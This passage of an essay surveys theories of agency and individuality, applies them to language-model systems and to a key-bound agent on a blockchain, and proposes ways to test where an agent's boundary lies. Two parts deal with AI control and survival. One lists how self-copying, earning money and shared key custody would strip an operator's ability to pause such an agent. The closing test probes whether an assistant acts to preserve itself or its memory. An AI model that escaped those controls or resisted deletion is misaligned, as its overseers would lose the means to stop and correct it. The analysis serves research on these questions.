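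The experimenters still decide what holding together means. Their test requires a single object, so a pattern that divided into two healthy copies would presumably fail, although dividing is usually a success for a bacterium. The spots avoid this problem because nobody scores them. Those that can't recolonise a cleared area leave fewer descendants there. Froese and his co-authors chose where and how often to clear the surface, which determined whether tails were an advantage, but creating an environment that favours some individuals isn't the same as setting them a goal.

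Whether a system was designed also doesn't determine whether it now maintains itself. Someone who used Gaul's method to derive a world for an individual they had specified in advance would have chosen both the individual and its physics. But the individual could still depend on its own activity to keep existing, as a spot does, unlike a thermostat.

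## What the accounts imply for modelling artificial agents

Most systems that engineers now call agents are programs, many of them built around a language model. Whether such a program is an agent is a separate question from how to model it. A modeller can represent a program as the agent in a perception-action loop without believing it is an agent, and one who does believe this still has to choose the variables that represent the program.

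### Do programs act only for someone else?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argued that programs are not agents and that no purely algorithmic system will become one. He had the language models of 2023 in mind, but the argument is about algorithms in general:

1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. An organism's first goal is to go on existing. It has this goal because it produces itself, and nobody had to set it.
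3. An algorithm doesn't produce itself. People provide its instructions, its objective, its data and the computer it runs on.
4. The algorithm's goals therefore come from those people, and it either acts on their behalf or doesn't act at all.

Jaeger accepts that a program can choose among tasks without human intervention. He also grants that a program can simulate self-production, as cellular automata and the lambda calculus show. But he thinks such a simulation would leave something out, partly for Rosen's disputed reasons and partly because engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, by contrast, enzymes read the DNA that specifies them, and they fold into their working shape only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. He argues that putting a program into a robot doesn't remove the separation between software and hardware.

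The third step can't support the argument alone, because where a goal came from doesn't determine what now depends on it. A child may take up the piano because a parent insists and later play for reasons of their own. The separation of software from hardware is a better reason, since it explains why a program usually loses nothing when it fails. Its files and the computer are still there. A harder case would be a program that ran a factory and used it to repair and replace the computers it ran on. That program would depend on its own success, although someone could still copy it to another machine, which nobody can do with a cell's metabolism.

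In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) also conclude that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to its makers. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded. They add that organisms come only from earlier organisms, and that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials. Descent from earlier organisms seems too strong a requirement for agency. A cell that chemists assembled from simple molecules would have no parent, but it might still feed, repair itself and swim towards food.

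### Agency without self-production

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. On their account, three things always influence what an agent does next: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of actions it is capable of, and its environment. The agent's actions and goals change these three things in turn.

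Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish the autonomy that agency requires from two other kinds. A robotic laboratory that forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results is self-driven, because it can run for a long time without human feedback. A single-celled organism is self-regulating, because it keeps itself alive. Neither kind of autonomy is enough for agency, which requires behavior that reflects the individual's own history. They say a single-celled organism's response to light depends on what kind of organism it is, not on what it has learned.

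The bacterium, the clearest agent in the 2009 account, therefore falls below this threshold, while a machine could in principle pass it. The simulated swimming cells suggest that the threshold is less clear, since whether a food attracted a cell depended on what that cell had absorbed earlier. But absorbing a chemical is at most a very simple kind of learning. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but suggested that combining them with specialised modules and a memory of past events might produce an agent.

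Others would drop the threshold for agency. John Symons and Syed Abumusab, cited by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, proposed in 2024 to study agency in dimensions and degrees. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) treats autonomy as the degree to which a system governs itself, and on a permissive reading most agents built on language models have some. The paper describes such properties as ones an observer ascribes to a system, and notes that many researchers consider self-sustainability unattainable for digital agents. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues does not require self-production either. Google DeepMind (2022) presented it as an experimental process for assessing whether a system contains an agent.

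van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold on practical grounds. People rely on machines but trust agents, and a system that only resembles an agent still needs fail-safes. That is a reason to decide how far to trust a system, but a single threshold may be a poor guide. A system could have a rich individual history and still be unreliable with money. Degrees have their own difficulty, because they need not form one scale. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, points out that whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

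### Acting unprompted and constituting oneself

An agent acts unprompted if it does something nobody instructed it to do. It constitutes itself if its own activity produces and maintains what it consists of. The first depends on how its behavior relates to its instructions, and the second on what keeps it existing.

Self-maintenance and self-initiated action can occur separately. The simulated cell from 1974 repairs its membrane but does not search for anything. An agent built on a language model may take many steps that nobody asked for, but people supply its weights, servers and electricity. Gardner and Baulin (2025) draw a similar distinction between "agentic" systems, which are inspired by agency and often partly autonomous, and "agential" systems, which produce themselves and are so far only biological.

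Jaeger's argument concerns self-production, so unprompted behavior is not a counterexample to it. His conclusion also does not guarantee that a program will keep to the goals its operators had in mind, even if it has no goals of its own in his sense. To predict what a program will do, an engineer needs to know about its training, tools and permissions, whether or not it counts as an agent.

### An agent with its own key

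One recent project gives a program an identity that doesn't rest on its operator's word. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, put an agent on a test network of Solana, a public blockchain. (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it.) The agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. All of them follow from a private key, a secret number that also serves to sign the agent's actions. The same key always gives the same weights, and a different key gives unrelated ones. At the start, the blockchain stores a fingerprint of the weights. Each later step then works as follows:

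1. The network combines its previous state with a new input to produce its next state and an action.
2. The host computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the step used the registered weights without revealing the key.
3. The program signs the step with the key.
4. The computers that run the blockchain check the proof, the signature and the link to the previous step. If any check fails, they reject the step.

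They rejected a step in which Suzuki had substituted other weights. The main run lasted 2.36 days, with two restarts from the host computer.

An extended version also charges for each step. The agent's account started with 12,000,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency, and each step cost 10,000. The rules block further steps once the balance falls to 10,000,000, so the account could pay for 200 steps. Suzuki's run stopped after 168 steps, with 10,320,000 lamports left. Currency on the test network has no value, and the agent earns nothing.

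Suzuki compares the agent with the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and claims to meet only one, in a limited sense:

| Condition | What the agent has | Suzuki's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | weights and a signed history that belong to one key | met, but only as being identifiable and persistent |
| Interactional asymmetry | an extension in which the agent starts a query at each step | approached, since a cooperative partner supplies the answers |
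| Normativity | an account that must not run out | approached, since designers imposed the rule |

Even the first claim is weaker than it may sound, because the 2009 condition requires a system's own activity to mark it off from its surroundings, and here an operator created the key and other computers do the checking. Suzuki says that the agent has no metabolic boundary and doesn't produce itself. Its identity also depends on its weights staying fixed, apart from an occasional replacement by another set derived from the same key, whereas a bacterium keeps its organisation while replacing its molecules. Ordinary training would break the weights' link to the key.

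The key doesn't determine how many individuals there are, either. Its holder could register agents with the same weights on several blockchains, and each would have its own history. A thief who copied the key could act as the agent, and the system offers no way to recover from the theft. The key does provide evidence of which network took a recorded step, which is useful for holding someone to account.

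Nobody can now change the programs' rules on the blockchain, but the operator can still stop the agent. It continues only while Solana runs, the account has funds, somebody produces the proofs and somebody signs the inputs. Suzuki expects that later additions, if made, such as earning money, shared custody of the key and self-copying, would remove these controls one by one. Suzuki therefore wants a committee to have a way to pause agents before anyone builds one that both earns money and copies itself.

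### Boundaries in utility theory

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, looks for boundaries in how parts of the world influence one another, whereas a key records an identity that somebody assigned. He is partly motivated by a gap in utility theory, which gives each agent preferences but doesn't specify where the agent ends or what it keeps if others refuse to cooperate.

The second omission matters in bargaining. Suppose two people can share 10 coins if they agree. In John Nash's solution, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. If the first person has 4 coins to fall back on and the second has none, they should split the 10 coins 7 to 3. But if the second person can destroy the first person's 4 coins if talks fail, the split becomes 5 to 5. Nash's solution takes the fallback as given. A boundary that others respect,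 such as the walls of a house, can keep it fixed.

Critch divides the complete state of the world at each time into four parts: the interior or viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The interior mainly controls A, as a body controls its movements, and the environment mainly controls P. This resembles Friston's division, but Critch doesn't assume that organisms minimise surprise, and he thinks many of them settle for outcomes that are good enough. He also allows a boundary to leak. Infiltration is the influence that gets in without passing through P:

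I(V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub>; E<sub>t</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>),

combined over time, for example as an average. Exfiltration is the corresponding influence of the interior on the outside that doesn't pass through A.

For example, suppose a program has one bit of memory and is meant to set it to its input bit. One time in ten, at random, another program writes its own bit into the memory instead. If the input and the other program's bit are independent fair coin tosses, infiltration is about 0.05 bits per step. If the other program wrote to the memory every time, infiltration would be 1 bit per step.

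The last part of the definition is a decision rule, which predicts the next interior and active states from V, A and P alone. Critch measures how badly the rule describes what the system does. If there is any infiltration, no such rule can be exactly right. A rule that stays accurate over a long period therefore implies that the boundary stayed fairly intact and that the system's decisions didn't destroy it. A system that reliably makes choices that are poor by other standards still has a decision rule, as long as those choices don't end the pattern.

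Critch argues that the preference "keep my boundary intact" has an advantage over other preferences because it refers only to information and causes, so others can check its meaning. He distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other's if each one's own decision rule leads it to open. He conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms of this kind, but says he has no theorem yet.

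### Can the boundary follow a moving agent?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant welcomed the proposal but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides, or neither, may control some of its features. He also suggested that the boundary belongs to both the agent and the environment. Another reader asked about babies, who acquire boundaries gradually, and dying people, who gradually lose them. The measures can partly accommodate these cases because infiltration comes in degrees. But they apply only after someone has divided the world into V, A, P and E, and in the case of an embryo, the reader was asking about that division.

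Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presents a more basic objection, which he attributes to Sam Eisenstat. If an agent turns left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed blanket fits both cases. Biehl and colleagues had raised the same problem, counterfactual variation, in 2016. A modeller could represent the agent with a single variable wherever it goes, but would then have to identify the agent before computing a blanket.

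John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity, not just a set of variables from the original model, as long as the inside and the outside are independent once it is known. Demski accepted that his argument had assumed too much. He gave the example of the temperature at the surface of the skin, which can be calculated from the physical state of the world even though the skin moves. But he added that such quantities may lose their connection to a causal model, and Critch needs that connection to distinguish inputs from outputs.

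The reply answers the objection in principle, but calculating skin temperature from a list of particles requires a rule for finding the skin. Coordinates centred on a glider raised the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) suggests that machine learning methods could find quantities that stay the same as an agent moves. It also acknowledges that every real boundary leaks. Software is easier to locate because operators usually keep records of which machine is running which program. These records serve as the rule unless a program copies itself without leaving a record.

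### Which part of a language-model system is the individual?

A language model's weights are a file of fixed numbers. Nisioti and colleagues note that the model is inactive until something calls it. A running instance uses the weights to produce text, and its state depends entirely on its context window, the text it can process at once. Many systems add a memory that lasts between sessions, tools such as a web browser, and a control loop that selects the model's next input.

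If 1,000 people use the same model weights at once, there could be one individual or 1,000. Nisioti and colleagues suggest thinking of the weights and architecture as a genotype and the behavior as a phenotype. On this analogy, individuals share weights as identical twins share a genome. For language-based agents, Suzuki instead proposes that the memory and control loop can carry the agent's identity, since the model may belong to an outside company. The individual is then a signed sequence of prompts and memories, and it continues even if a different model produces each reply.

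The three candidates give different answers to ordinary events:

| Event | Weights | Running instance | Memory with its control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session ends and the system saves its memory | unaffected | ends | continues |
| The developer installs a new model and keeps the memory | replaced | ends, and another starts | continues |
| An operator starts two instances from one saved memory | still one | two | one becomes two |
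| Someone deletes the memory during a session | unaffected | continues | ends |

Suzuki's small network counts as an impostor if its weights are replaced, but a language-based agent remains the same agent. These answers are consistent as engineering, because in each case the key protects whatever the designer can control, but they don't amount to a theory of what makes something one individual. Hallgren (2025) says in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that researchers still lack a basic theory of when a collection of components becomes a unified agent.

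The earlier accounts don't settle the question either. Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, a typical system of this kind contains no closed set of constraints, because people outside it maintain the weights and the servers. A memory file may shape what the program writes into it next, but it doesn't decay if left alone, so it isn't precarious. Krakauer's organismal individuality, by contrast, is too inclusive. Any stored file predicts its own next state perfectly, so a forgotten backup would score as well as a file in use.

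Observers also disagree about what kind of thing a language model is. According to *A Phylogeny of Agents*, which applies the idea of frame dependence, language models seem like conversational partners to some users and statistical pattern-matchers to computer scientists. For many purposes, the lack of a single answer does no harm. For example, a company needs the running instance to trace a harmful message and the weights to correct a fault in all copies.

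### Choosing and testing a boundary

A fixed boundary is harmless as long as it meets Biehl's condition that every combination of values inside it is a state of the same individual. A chess program meets this condition during one game, and so does a delivery robot on one trip if nobody changes its parts. The usual reinforcement learning models suit both. The robot doesn't produce itself, but that doesn't affect predictions of its route.

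An agent's boundary becomes misleading when the agent can copy itself, merge with another, rewrite its memory or move part of its reasoning elsewhere. Swarup notes that belief-desire-intention models, which represent an agent by what it believes, wants and plans, have largely taken for granted that the agent is separate. Yet people and programs do some of their thinking with outside tools. Suppose an attacker tampers with the software that someone uses to plan investments. If the boundary is the person's skin, the person has received bad information, and better judgment might help. If the boundary includes the software, the attack has damaged the planning itself. The person may then be unable to notice the damage, which is why Swarup wants agents in such models to monitor their own agency.

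Four statements would make a model's assumptions easier to check:

- which variables belong to the agent, and for how long;
- what happens to the agent's identity when it stops, restarts, divides or merges;
- who supplies the goal, and what failure changes for the system;
- what must keep working outside the boundary for the agent to continue, as in Suzuki's list of proofs, funds and signed inputs.

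Experiments can reveal errors in some of these assumptions. To look for outside influences that bypass the agent's inputs, a modeller can change something outside the agent while keeping those inputs the same and see whether its memory or actions change. To check an attributed goal, they can change what the actions achieve and see whether the agent adapts, as in the test by Kenton and colleagues. If the model treats the agent as maintaining itself, they can damage a part and see whether the agent restores it without help. Repeating the analysis with another plausible boundary should show whether a conclusion depends on where the boundary lies.

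Suppose a developer tests whether an assistant acts to preserve itself by telling it that the session will end, and the assistant does nothing to prevent this. That is evidence against self-preservation if the individual is the running instance, but if the individual is the memory with its control loop, and the developer had promised to save the memory, nothing was at risk. The results of rewarding survival would also depend on which of these is treated as the individual. The developer can distinguish the two by running four versions of the test, in which the session either ends or continues and the memory is either saved or deleted. If the assistant intervenes only when its memory is about to be deleted, a model that treats the session as the individual will be wrong about what the assistant protects.
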